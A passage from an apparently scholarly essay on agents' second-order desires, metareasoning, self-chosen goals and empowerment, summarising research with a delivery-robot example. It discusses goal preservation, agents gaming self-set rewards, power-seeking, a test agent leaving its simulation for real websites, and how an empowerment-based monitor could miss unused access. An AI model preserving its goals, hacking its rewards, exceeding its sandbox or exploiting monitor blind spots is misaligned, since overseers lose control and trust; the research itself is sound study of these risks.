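An agent that prepares for tomorrow only because it wants to get whatever it will want tomorrow is like the person Smith criticized. Tonight it cares about litter only because it will want to collect it, and coming to want something easier would suit it just as well. A robot built on Dreier's model would want to come to care about whatever its next job required. Once it cared about clean streets, it would have a direct reason to keep the map, and a reason not to cut its target to one bag, since that would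 leave the streets dirty. The robot's general desire to care about whatever its job requires is second-order in Frankfurt's sense, because it is a desire to have certain desires. It resembles a case in a footnote to Frankfurt's 1971 essay, where a man admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves them, without knowing what that is.

The charge of fetishism is weaker when the desire is for future ability. People don't usually consider it a fetish to keep some savings for whatever they may later need. Preparing for whatever one may later want becomes a problem mainly when an agent can choose its own future desires.

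The wish for ability and the wish for certain desires sometimes coincide. An unwilling addict who seeks treatment wants to be able to have the will he wants, which is how Frankfurt defines free will. A robot that wants to be able to switch off its preference for quiet streets has a small version of the same wish. A wish for a faster motor or a larger budget is only a wish for ability.

### How much a wanton can invest

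An agent can devote great effort to becoming more able without having any second-order desires. The robot that spent six hours of its shift on upgrades needed no preference about its own preferences. Frankfurt allows for this, since he says a wanton may have "rational faculties of a high order" and may deliberate about how to get what he wants. A wanton addict could spend years studying chemistry to make his own supply. An agent can therefore seek power on a large scale without the capacity to reflect on its own desires.

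The wanton's weakness is that his desires may not last. In his 2004 lectures, Frankfurt explained caring about something as wanting it and wanting to go on wanting it. Someone with an idle urge to flick away a crumb would lose nothing if the urge vanished, but someone who cares about a goal will try to revive the desire if it starts to fade. If the wanton chemist loses his taste for the drug in his second year, he will stop, and his training will have served no purpose of his. The robot avoids this problem because its designers have fixed its reward.

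A wanton might stop being one if it plans well enough. Suppose the robot predicts that its desire to deliver parcels will fade next week, and that it will then deliver fewer parcels. To prevent this, it has a reason to keep the desire and make sure that it continues to act on it. Later writers on AI call this goal preservation. The robot would have a second-order volition by the 1971 definitions, even though it has never considered whether parcels are worth delivering, because Frankfurt puts no essential restriction on the basis for forming one.

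Charles Taylor's essay in the same volume offers a better description of this robot. Taylor contrasts a "simple weigher", who puts off lunch so that he can both swim and eat, with a "strong evaluator", who may reject a desire as cowardly or base even when it conflicts with nothing else he wants. The robot is a simple weigher, even when it weighs its own desires. An agent that guards or edits its desires for the sake of results shows how far ahead it plans, but not whether it would ever judge a goal unworthy and drop it.

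In his later lectures, Frankfurt denies the wanton some abilities he had earlier granted it. He says unreflective creatures can behave intelligently, as a fly does when it dodges a swat, but can't deliberate, make decisions or regard anything as a goal. By this standard the robot that plans three upgrades isn't deliberating, though it would still end the shift with 32 deliveries.

### Second-order attitudes in AI systems

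Recent work on AI agents has taken up Frankfurt's question, though with limited evidence. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) proposes three necessary conditions for an AI system to be a person: agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness. Self-awareness includes knowing facts about oneself, knowing that those facts apply to oneself, introspection, and self-reflection. Ward defines self-reflection as the ability to evaluate and change oneself, and discusses Frankfurt's second-order volitions as part of it. Ward thinks this matters for safety because researchers often assume that an AI agent's goals are fixed, while a system that could reflect on its goals might change them.

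Ward cited experiments on introspection. In one, language models trained to make high-risk decisions could describe this tendency, although the training data contained no description of it. In another, models seemed to use internal information to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Ward knew of no evaluations of self-reflection and found it unclear whether any system of the time was capable of it.

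The experiments on introspection don't fill that gap. An accurate report of a taste for risk shows only that a model can describe one of its first-order tendencies. An addict can know that he is an addict and still be either unwilling or wanton. Asking a model whether it likes its taste for risk would not settle much either, because people often write about wishing they wanted other things, and a model trained on their writing can readily produce similar sentences. Better evidence would be a model that repeatedly gave something up to change which of its tendencies governed its later behaviour. Even then, researchers would have to check whether the change was just useful for the task, as it was for the robot with a preference against its own detours.

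In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) place self-reflection among the capacities of more sophisticated agents, beyond seven more basic ones such as planning and learning. They also observe that people still set the end goals of most AI systems, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and that the system is free only to choose subgoals and carry out plans. Humans and other natural agents also form and revise their end goals. This observation describes how people use AI systems and leaves open what attitudes a system has. An employee who takes every assignment from a manager can still wish to be less impatient in carrying it out, and in principle a machine could too.

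Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, makes the most direct challenge to using second-order attitudes as a test. He argues that we can hold an AI system responsible only if it is committed to the relevant norms. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he denies that a higher-order disposition amounts to a commitment. Someone may be disposed to become a compulsive user of social media without thinking that they ought to be one. This argument concerns dispositions, whereas a second-order volition is a preference, so it doesn't refute Frankfurt's account. But it does mean that a machine's tendency to acquire new tendencies is poor evidence that it endorses them.

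Fleig-Goldstein also doubts that researchers will be able to identify a model's desires from its internal activity in the foreseeable future. He notes that some methods for detecting a language model's beliefs this way failed when researchers merely negated the sentences, and he thinks desires would be harder to detect. Even in people, he argues, a brain scan that revealed a thought about a dog on a mat would not show whether the person believed the dog was there, wanted it to be there or dreaded its being there.

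He therefore proposes a behavioural test for a capacity he calls meta-reflection. A system has this capacity with respect to a goal if, when its internal limits change, it changes how it thinks so that it keeps performing as well as its resources allow. For example, if the delivery robot loses half its memory and can no longer compare complete routes, it switches to driving to the nearest address first, which is the best method it can still run. Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a commitment, and supports the claim with cases from humans, animals and machines.

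An experimenter can run the test without settling whether the machine has beliefs or desires. But the test holds the goal constant and measures how well the system adapts in pursuing it. The robot that changes its method of choosing routes has shown that it can manage its own thinking to deliver parcels. It hasn't shown any preference about whether delivering parcels should be what motivates it, so a rational wanton could pass the test.

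## Meta-control: agents that regulate their own learning and goals, from 1991

Meta-control is an agent's regulation of its own thinking, learning, effort and choice of goals. For example, a delivery robot that loses half its memory can regulate its thinking by switching to a simpler way of choosing routes. Much of the research on meta-control starts from the fact that thinking and practice can improve later results but take time the agent could spend on something else.

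### The value of thinking before acting

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave this trade-off a general form in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). The value of a computation is the expected gain from choosing better after it, minus what the agent loses by performing it. An agent should perform the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value, it should stop computing and act. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when I. J. Good, among others, suggested using it to control search in chess.

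Suppose option A is worth 5 and option B is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0. B is worth 4 on average, so an agent that has to choose now should take A. If it can check B first, it will take B when B is worth 8 and A otherwise, which raises its expected result from 5 to ½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it uses up less than 1.5. If A were worth 9, checking B would have no value, because the agent would choose A whatever it found.

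The calculation is harder when one computation is useful only together with another. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a computation assuming the agent continues optimally afterwards. Suppose option A is worth 6, and option B has two parts, each equally likely to be worth 4 or 0. After checking one part, the agent would value B at either 6 or 2, neither of which is a reason to drop A. A program that looks only one step ahead will therefore check nothing. But if the first part turns out well, a second check has an even chance of showing that B is worth 8. The full plan raises the expected result from 6 to 6.5 and takes one and a half checks on average, so it is worthwhile if each check subtracts less than a third of a point from the result. Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule may stop too early but never continues when it would be best to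 stop.

They also proved that an optimal agent's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per computation. Perfect information is worth 1.5 in the first example, so if each computation lowers utility by 0.1, the average can't exceed 15. A single run may still go on much longer if the evidence keeps cancelling out.

Russell tried the approach on the board game Othello in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*. His program won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six moves deep. Eight games are too few to show which program plays better, but Russell's examined only about 76,000 positions, roughly a sixtieth of the standard program's 4.6 million.

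De Sabbata and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to language models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, the reward for a chain of reasoning is the increase in the log probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token, or piece of text. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.8 adds about 1.39 to the reward, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about 0.05. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, 500 tokens of reasoning would subtract 0.5, so they would be worth writing only in the first case. Models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, point out that the method improves how a model uses reasoning it can already do but adds no new way of monitoring that reasoning. They propose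 that a model should assess a task before starting it, because models that begin with a poor approach seldom recover, but they have not tested the proposal.

An agent that follows Russell and Wefald's rule wants to think only as long as thinking might improve its choice, and has no desire to become a better thinker. It can still have a reason to learn for the future if its calculation covers more than one decision. If the agent in the first example will face the same choice twenty times and sees the results only at the end, a single check is worth 30.

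### How much effort to make

Psychologists use a similar calculation to explain mental effort. In the Stroop task, people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to say the colour of the print. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the colour takes what psychologists call cognitive control. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that the brain chooses what to concentrate on, and how hard, by estimating

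EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal).

The signal consists of an instruction, such as "attend to the colour", and a strength. The sum is over the possible outcomes, and the cost rises with the strength of the signal.

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points. Weak effort subtracts 1 point and gives 60% accuracy, moderate effort subtracts 2 and gives 90%, and strong effort subtracts 4 and gives 95%. The expected scores are 5, 7 and 5.5, so moderate effort is best. If a correct answer earned 50 points, strong effort would be best, at 43.5 against 43 for moderate effort. Now suppose the reward is 10 again, but practice has raised the accuracy of weak effort to 95%. Weak effort then scores 8.5, while moderate effort would score only 8 even with perfect accuracy. In this model, someone who has mastered a task has less reason to concentrate on it, although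 they may value the results as much as ever.

Experiments support the theory's main predictions about behaviour. Frömer, Lin and colleagues found that people put in more effort when success paid more and when the payment depended more on how well they did (*Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, 2021). The theory's claim about the brain is less certain. Shenhav and colleagues proposed that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, does the calculation. Scans show less activity there as people practise a task. But Vriens, Vassena and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about what this region does (*Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, 2025).

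In the formula, an outcome's value includes the discounted value of whatever the agent can do next, so effort can be worthwhile as an investment. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* describes rats that seemed to invest in this way. They could have earned more at first by responding quickly and at random, but they chose a more demanding strategy, learned the task faster, and came close to maximizing their total reward. This doesn't show that the rats calculated anything, since an inherited tendency to take care over unfamiliar tasks could have the same effect.

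Calculating the value of effort takes effort, and so does deciding whether to calculate it. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, suggest that the brain avoids this regress by using rough estimates. It might compare how much careful choice matters in the present situation with the average reward it could get by using the time for something else. They concede that the second estimate leaves out activities whose benefits come later, such as training an employee who performs badly.

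*Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* (Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues, 2018) presents the Learned Value of Control model, in which an agent uses experience instead of calculation to learn how much reward effort tends to bring when certain features are present. To judge a new situation, the agent adds up the learned contributions of the features it recognizes and subtracts a penalty for the effort. It also varies its choices somewhat, which lets it learn about kinds of effort whose value it doesn't yet know. The model reproduced the results of five experiments on attention and interference, and fitted them better than two simpler learning rules did.

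An agent that learns in this way can exert effort where it brings no reward. Suppose effort has been worth 3 points whenever a stimulus was blue, and 3 points whenever the word was "red". The first time the agent sees the word "red" in blue, it expects effort to be worth 6 points, even if it is worth nothing there. Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task* by letting people choose on each trial between naming the colour and reading the word. Participants first learned that certain colours and certain words each signalled a reward for naming the colour. They then saw stimuli that combined two of these features, where only the easier task, reading the word, earned a reward.

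As the model predicted, participants chose the harder task too often for these combinations. They made this mistake more often, and earned less, if they had had more trials in which a single feature made it profitable to name the colour. Everyone improved with experience of the combinations, so the excess effort was not permanent. A robot with learned values of this kind might keep installing upgrades for a while after its depot had limited the number of parcels.

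### Holding on to a goal or staying open to others

An agent has to regulate more than how hard it concentrates. The psychologist Thomas Goschke has described a dilemma between shielding a goal from distraction and staying open to signs that another goal has become more important. For example, ignoring noise can help someone finish reading a page, but it may also make them miss a fire alarm.

In principle, an agent can treat this as another question about the value of information. Suppose a delivery robot makes one fewer delivery per shift if it checks its messages, and with probability q there is a message about an urgent job worth five extra deliveries. The robot should check if 5q is greater than 1, or q is above one fifth. A robot that ignores its messages may also keep pursuing an ability it no longer needs, like the one that kept upgrading because it didn't know about the depot's new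 limit.

Researchers disagree about whether people face a general trade-off between stability and flexibility. Such a trade-off would explain why people are slower to switch tasks just after a trial in which they had to resist a competing response. Mayr and Grätz (2024), in *Does cognitive control have a general stability/flexibility tradeoff problem?*, reviewed experiments on task switching and found surprisingly weak evidence for it. In an eye-tracking experiment, people switched more easily at the moments when they were also better at ignoring the irrelevant task. Studies that compare individuals mostly find that stability and flexibility are positively correlated or unrelated. People get better at switching when switches become frequent, but mainly at the particular switches they have practised.

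Mayr and Grätz suggest that people store tasks as something like locations on a map. A more detailed map makes neighbouring tasks easier to tell apart and easier to find, so it helps with both stability and flexibility. But they warn that few of the experiments analysed speed and accuracy together, so a change in how cautiously people respond could hide a trade-off between stability and flexibility or look like one.

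Supporters of the dilemma have partly accepted the criticism. Bartossek, Möschl and colleagues, including Goschke, acknowledge that few studies have tested the assumption directly and that recent results cast doubt on an unavoidable trade-off. Janker, Musslick and Dreisbach, in *Control Dilemmas Exist on Different Levels of Information Processing*, reply that experiments can affect stability at one level of processing and flexibility at another, and argue that the two do trade off when both concern whole tasks. A machine need not share the human limitation. A robot with a second processor that reads messages while it drives could stay open to new information with little interference to its driving.

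### Rewards for getting better

All these models value learning and effort for the results they produce in a task. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have instead built agents that are rewarded for learning itself. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) traces this approach through the work of Jürgen Schmidhuber, beginning in 1991, and of Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues in 2007. An agent rewarded for learning progress looks for situations in which it expects its predictions to improve. The equivalent for skills is competence progress, which rewards the agent for performing better.

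Rewarding improvement helps because a reward for either success or failure can leave an agent stuck. Suppose a robot can practise three activities. It always opens a familiar door. It guesses coin tosses correctly half the time, however long it practises. It gets a parcel up a steep ramp 20% of the time, and an hour's practice would raise this to 50%. A reward for success would keep it at the door forever. A reward for failure would send it to the ramp until it succeeded more than half the time, and then to the coin tosses forever. A reward for improvement gives 30 points for an hour on the ramp and nothing for the other two. Once an hour on the ramp raises its success rate only from 95% to 96%, the reward falls to 1 point, and the robot will prefer almost any new skill it can learn.

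If the reward counted only increases in skill, the robot could keep earning it by forgetting and relearning. Each time its skill on the ramp fell from 95% to 60% and recovered, it would earn 35 points. Subtracting declines from the reward would bring the overall gain to zero. Progress in prediction can also be difficult to measure, because errors in predicting images or sounds are often very noisy. Measuring progress in a skill avoids this problem.

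Gershman describes a 2007 agent with several "experts", each of which learned its own way of acting, and a selector that chose which expert was in control. During a "childhood" phase, the selector's reward depended on how far the chosen expert was exceeding its own expectations, so it favoured experts that were likely to improve. People seem to choose similarly. In experiments, adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks at which they were improving, which were neither very easy nor very hard for them.

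### Goals that an agent chooses for itself

In a paper published in December 2025, Gershman asks where an agent's goals could come from. He treats the choice of goals as a decision problem above the ordinary one. At the lower level, the agent has a goal and receives a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. At the higher level, each action is the choice of a goal, and the situation includes facts about the agent itself, such as how well it expects to do. He calls the higher-level value function a subjective function because it depends on the agent's state. Two robots in the same street, with the same abilities, could have reason to choose different goals because one underestimates its abilities.

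Designers could choose many subjective functions, and Gershman gives five criteria for a good one. The agent should cover a broad range of goals rather than circle among a few. It should expand this range efficiently, by choosing goals it can achieve and moving on soon after it achieves them. It should be able to reuse computations it already performs at the lower level. The function should be hard to satisfy by self-deception, and it should not depend heavily on designers' choices about how to describe the agent's situation, such as whether to include hunger.

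A function that simply favoured valuable goals would fail the first test, because the agent would return again and again to the nearest goal it could reach. Gershman proposes expected prediction error instead. Many learning agents already compute a prediction error at every step, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of what will follow, minus the previous estimate. If the agent's estimates stay fixed while it pursues a goal, the discounted sum of these errors reduces to

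U = V − V̂,

where V is the true value of pursuing the goal from the present state and V̂ is the agent's own estimate of it.

For example, suppose a robot is two steps from its goal and certain to reach it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of its present position is 0.9² = 0.81. The robot estimates the value of this position at 0.3, of the next at 0.5, and of the goal at 1. The first error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.15, the second is 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the third is 0, since the goal is worth what the robot expected. The discounted errors add up to 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.51, which equals 0.81 − 0.3 because the estimates for the later positions cancel out.

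The next example gives a robot four possible goals.

| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | U = V − V̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar delivery | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Delivery up the ramp | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut through the market | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Delivery to a locked building | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes value always chooses the familiar delivery, while one that maximizes U chooses the ramp. As it succeeds there, its estimate rises towards 0.7 and U falls to zero, so the robot no longer prefers the ramp. While it is pursuing the ramp, though, its initial estimate is constant, so maximizing U also maximizes V, and the robot pursues the goal as efficiently as an ordinary agent would.

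Gershman also allows a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, where α is the weight on value. At α = 0.2, the ramp scores 0.54 and the familiar delivery 0.18. Once the robot has mastered the ramp, the ramp's score falls to 0.14, so the familiar delivery becomes the better choice. If α is above about 0.71, the robot never tries the ramp. Depending on α, the mixture can therefore lead an agent to explore for a period and then work steadily, or not to explore.

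One difficulty is that the agent doesn't know V. If it could look up the true value of the ramp, it would correct its estimate and the difference would disappear. Instead, it has to predict where it will do better than it expects, perhaps from the kinds of goals for which its estimates have been wrong before. Gershman accepts that the agent must choose goals using such predictions, but he doesn't provide a method for learning them.

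The shortcut through the market shows another difficulty. Because the robot overrates its chances there, it expects disappointment and stays away, so it may never find out how good the shortcut is. Gershman sees this as support for the theory, since people at risk of Huntington's disease tend both to underestimate the risk and to avoid being tested. He explains the opposite behaviour, a preference for early news, by supposing that the animals in those experiments underestimated their rewards. Both explanations are possible, but unless researchers measure the estimates separately, the theory can fit either result.

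### Can such an agent deceive itself?

An agent that sets its own rewards might make everything rewarding. Evolution limits this in animals, because an animal that enjoyed dangerous falls would not live long, but a program has no such limit unless its designers add one. Gershman guards against this by having U measure surprise. If every state became rewarding, the agent's estimates would soon rise to match, and U would fall to zero. The agent could also try to keep its estimates low by learning slowly, but it would then act less well and lose value.

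This protection has gaps. Suppose the agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. V and V̂ both end up at 10, and U at zero. But at α = 0.2 the mixture still scores 2, far above the ramp's 0.54. Gershman suggests that people may differ in α and hence in how easily they deceive themselves. The argument about slow learning also assumes that an agent can't lower its estimates without spoiling its behaviour. If a robot could reset its estimate for the familiar delivery from 0.9 to 0 and keep its skill, it would find the delivery as exciting as on the first day.

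Gershman admits that such an agent may persist with poor goals. It alternates between choosing a goal and pursuing it, and during the pursuit only that goal brings reward. If a landslide blocks the way, the agent may keep looking for a route long after a different goal would have been better. People are often stubborn in the same way, and Gershman argues that this stubbornness can help when many goals compete for attention, computing resources are scarce or rewards are rare. An agent could reconsider its goal more often, but it would lose some of the saving from planning for one goal at a time.

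*Subjective functions* is a theoretical paper with no simulations. Gershman argues that expected prediction error meets the first four criteria but only asserts that it meets the fifth. He leaves open which settings work well and whether the method can handle very large numbers of goals. He supports the theory with earlier research on people and animals. In one experiment, young children who were told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, but those invited to make a game of it tended to jump for a higher one. This fits the theory, since jumping would teach them more about their own abilities, but it may also just be more fun.

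An agent of this kind selects its own desires, so it is closer to having second-order desires than a robot with a fixed reward is. However, it doesn't assess the rule it uses to select them, and it would drop a worthwhile goal as readily as a trivial one after mastering it.

### When the interest in ability fades

Suppose the depot again limits the robot to two parcels an hour, and each upgrade still doubles its speed. A robot that knows about the limit and calculates the value of its options will stop after one upgrade, while one that relies on learned values may stop a little later. Either way, the robot's interest in speed is instrumental and fades when extra speed no longer improves deliveries.

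A reward for competence progress makes improvement a final goal, so the result depends on how the designers measure competence. The motive to improve fades with mastery only if the skill has an upper limit. If they measure parcels delivered per hour, only the first upgrade earns a reward. If they measure top speed, each upgrade earns twice as much reward as the last, and the robot has a reason to upgrade all day.

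Gershman's robot would lose interest in any particular speed once it could predict reaching it, but it might then choose a higher speed or an entirely different skill, and it would keep looking for new abilities indefinitely. By contrast, an agent with a built-in reward for empowerment, a measure of how far its actions can affect what it later observes, would go on valuing its influence after it had learned to use it. Gershman regards the endless search for new goals as an advantage because he wants to explain open-ended learning, but a depot owner who needs parcels delivered might consider it a drawback. The values in his formula are those of goals the robot has chosen for itself, so unless the designers add a reward for deliveries, nothing brings the robot back to parcels, and it will still have a use for time, computing power and new places to practise.

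## Empowerment: control over the future as a built-in motive, from 2005

Gershman's robot loses interest in each skill once it can predict its own success. In 2005 the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a motive that doesn't fade with mastery. They suggested that an agent with no particular task should try to keep its control over the future high. They called this degree of control "empowerment".

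Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. They seem to use how well prepared they are as a rough stand-in for future success. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*, nobody arrives at this preference by comparing whole lives with and without a corkscrew. Klyubin and his colleagues had similarly argued that natural selection gives too little feedback to prepare an animal separately for every situation, but that a general tendency to stay in control would help in many of them. They wanted a measure of control that would apply equally to money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the sugar around a bacterium.

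### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. Imagine a robot that sends messages by where it chooses to stand. If it can reliably reach two places, its final position can answer one yes-or-no question, which is one bit. With four places it can answer two such questions, and each further doubling adds another bit. In symbols,

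empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

A is the action, or a sequence of actions chosen in advance, and S′ is what the agent observes afterwards. H(S′) is the uncertainty about S′ before the action is known, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The difference is the information the action carries about S′. The maximum is over p(a), the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity.

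Suppose a robot on a grid has five moves: north, south, east, west and staying put. If nothing happens by chance, the robot's actions determine where it ends up, so its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

| Starting point | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |

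The maximum matters because some routes lead to the same place. On open ground there are 25 two-step sequences but only 13 destinations. If the robot picked each sequence with equal probability, it would end up where it started a fifth of the time, and its position would carry only 3.54 bits. It reaches the maximum of 3.70 bits by choosing sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely.

The robot would have 3.70 bits of empowerment even if it never moved. *Keep Your Options Open*, a 2008 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, stresses that empowerment differs in this way from most other task-independent drives, which depend on what the agent actually does. An agent driven by empowerment works out what it could do from each neighbouring position and moves to the one with the most possibilities. Looking two steps ahead, the robot in the corner can move to a cell from which it could reach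 8 cells, counting that cell itself, then to cells with 11, 12 and finally 13, where it has no reason to move again.

Random noise makes the robot's next position more varied but doesn't give the robot more control over it. Suppose a strong wind carries the robot to one of the five nearest cells at random, whatever it does. Its next position is uncertain by 2.32 bits, and knowing the action doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so its empowerment is zero. If the wind blows only half the time, the robot reaches its chosen cell with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Its next position is still uncertain by 2.32 bits before the action is known, but by only 1.77 bits once it is known, so the robot's empowerment is the difference, 0.55 bits.

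### What empowered agents did in simulations

In the original demonstration, an agent with these five moves looked five steps ahead in a 10-by-10 maze. Its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the worst cells, where it could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best, where it could reach 46. On open ground it could have reached 61. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze, including parts more than five steps away. Salge and his co-authors warn that this relationship can fail if conditions change sharply beyond the agent's horizon.

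Another simulation added a box. When the agent could push the box and see where it went, empowerment was higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. The box made no difference if the agent could push it but not see it. A box that couldn't be moved lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's path. An agent motivated by empowerment therefore has a reason to gain new senses as well as new powers, but only where it can affect what it senses.

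Agents in these examples could change their surroundings only by pushing a box. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, let agents rebuild a small world of blocks inspired by the game Minecraft. An agent had twelve actions, such as moving, picking up a block and putting it down. To judge a position, it looked 15 actions ahead and counted the different places where it could end up. There are about 15 quadrillion sequences of that length, so it tried only 1,000, chosen at random. It then took the action that led to the position with the highest count.

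The researchers gave this same motive to three agents with different bodies. One could climb a step, one could not, and one could fly. Each had 1,000 turns in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lower five levels. The climber usually dug down and used the blocks to build something like a staircase, which gave it access to the upper levels. The flyer cleared the blocks from the middle, which were only obstacles to it. The agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got out of any hole it dug. The worlds made by the climber and the flyer each gave more empowerment to the kind of agent that made them than to the other kind.

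In a second experiment, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of its world. The agent usually took a block of earth from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. It had no goal of building a bridge and no penalty for dying. A dead agent can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero. Each step towards the bridge increased the number of places the agent could reach. In a third experiment, lava spread across the ground, and runs ended with an island, a cave, or a dam and trench, depending only on the random sampling.

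These agents had a perfect model of a very small world, and the researchers described typical outcomes rather than success rates. The results still show that a single motive can produce construction and self-protection without any instruction to build or survive. But an agent that had to learn how its world worked would face a further problem, because empowerment doesn't directly reward learning.

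In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), Massari, Biehl and colleagues tested whether empowerment could encourage exploration by adding an approximation of it to the reward of agents that otherwise earned a point only for finishing a task. The extra reward was higher when knowing the agent's action helped a neural network predict what the agent would see next. They compared this agent with a "curious" agent, which earned extra reward for unfamiliar sights, and with one that had no extra reward. They ran each agent ten times per task.

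On a task with three connected rooms, the empowerment agent took about 670,000 steps to succeed consistently, compared with 330,000 for the curious agent and 6.7 million for the agent without extra reward. On a task with a locked door, the three didn't differ significantly. On a third task, with a key and a corridor, the empowerment agent was fastest, at 210,000 steps, compared with 250,000 for the agent without extra reward and 280,000 for the curious agent. So an empowerment reward can help an agent explore, but how much it helps depends on the task.

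### Do people explore this way?

In the online game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements in pairs to create up to 720 elements. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players. They defined an element's empowerment as the number of further elements it could lead to. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one. This definition follows the spirit of the original measure but counts options instead of calculating a channel capacity.

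Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment. They were also more likely to keep playing after making such elements, whereas recent success alone made them slightly more likely to stop. A combination of empowerment and a preference for little-used elements described their choices better than that preference alone. The effect of empowerment disappeared in a version of the game without recognizable elements, where players couldn't guess which elements would combine.

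The study gives good evidence that people consider future options when they explore, but it doesn't show that they value those options for their own sake. Brändle and her colleagues conclude that people have an intrinsic drive for empowerment, since the game offers no outside reward. A simpler explanation is that players adopt the game's aim of discovering elements, which gives them an instrumental reason to prefer an element that leads to 83 others. Both explanations predict that the effect will vanish when players can't foresee what an element might lead to.

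In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave the same game to language models. In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average, GPT-4o discovered 35, and two versions of Llama 3.1 discovered 25 and 9. The model o1, which reasons at length before it answers, discovered 177. Empowerment had almost no influence on the choices of most models but influenced o1 more than it did people. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step, with a hint about strategy, did not significantly improve its score. These models are about two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. Still, the difference between o1 and the other models fits the idea that an agent can come to favour useful options by reasoning about the task, without a built-in drive.

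### Estimates for language model agents

Counting outcomes is difficult when an agent works in text, because two different sentences can describe the same situation. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method that avoids counting. They record an agent at work and convert each text into numbers that represent its meaning. They then train one network to match the agent's present situation to later ones, and a second to do the same when also given the agent's action. The second network's average improvement over the first is their estimate of how much information the action carries about later situations.

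They estimate this information for the actions the agent tends to take, rather than for the best possible mix of actions, and call the result effective empowerment. A robot on open ground that always goes north has an empowerment of 2.32 bits, but its effective empowerment is zero because anyone who knows its situation can predict its action and the result.

Song and colleagues' estimates tracked the exact values well in two simple games where they could calculate both. They also tested whether effective empowerment could indicate how capable an agent is. In one of the games, an agent that reasoned step by step had an estimated empowerment of 0.19 bits, while one that didn't had 0.01 bits and performed worse. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, agents with higher estimates generally earned more reward in three of the four areas.

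Higher effective empowerment didn't always go with better performance. It didn't on the simulated shopping site, perhaps because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on moving around the site. On the Reddit tasks, one model had high effective empowerment but did badly, and in about 40% of its attempts it had left the simulation for outside websites, often the real Reddit. In a set of customer-service tasks where all the models nearly always failed, the smallest models had the highest estimates because they invented invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. Each message depended on the command, so the commands raised the estimate even though they didn't help the customer.

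Song and his colleagues also tested whether the method could detect when an agent gains access. They required agents to find a username and password on a hidden page before working on an online shop's administration site. GPT-4o, with memory of its previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Nobody had labelled the login as important, but the method gave typing valid login details an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, but an approximation can.

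GPT-4o had to log in to do the job, so the login is weak evidence that it wanted access. Song and his colleagues accept that high empowerment need not mean that an agent seeks power. A monitor that relied on this measure could also miss power that an agent has but is not using. An agent that held an administrator's password but followed a fixed routine would have almost no effective empowerment, however much it could do by changing its behaviour.

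### Is empowerment a good thing to want?

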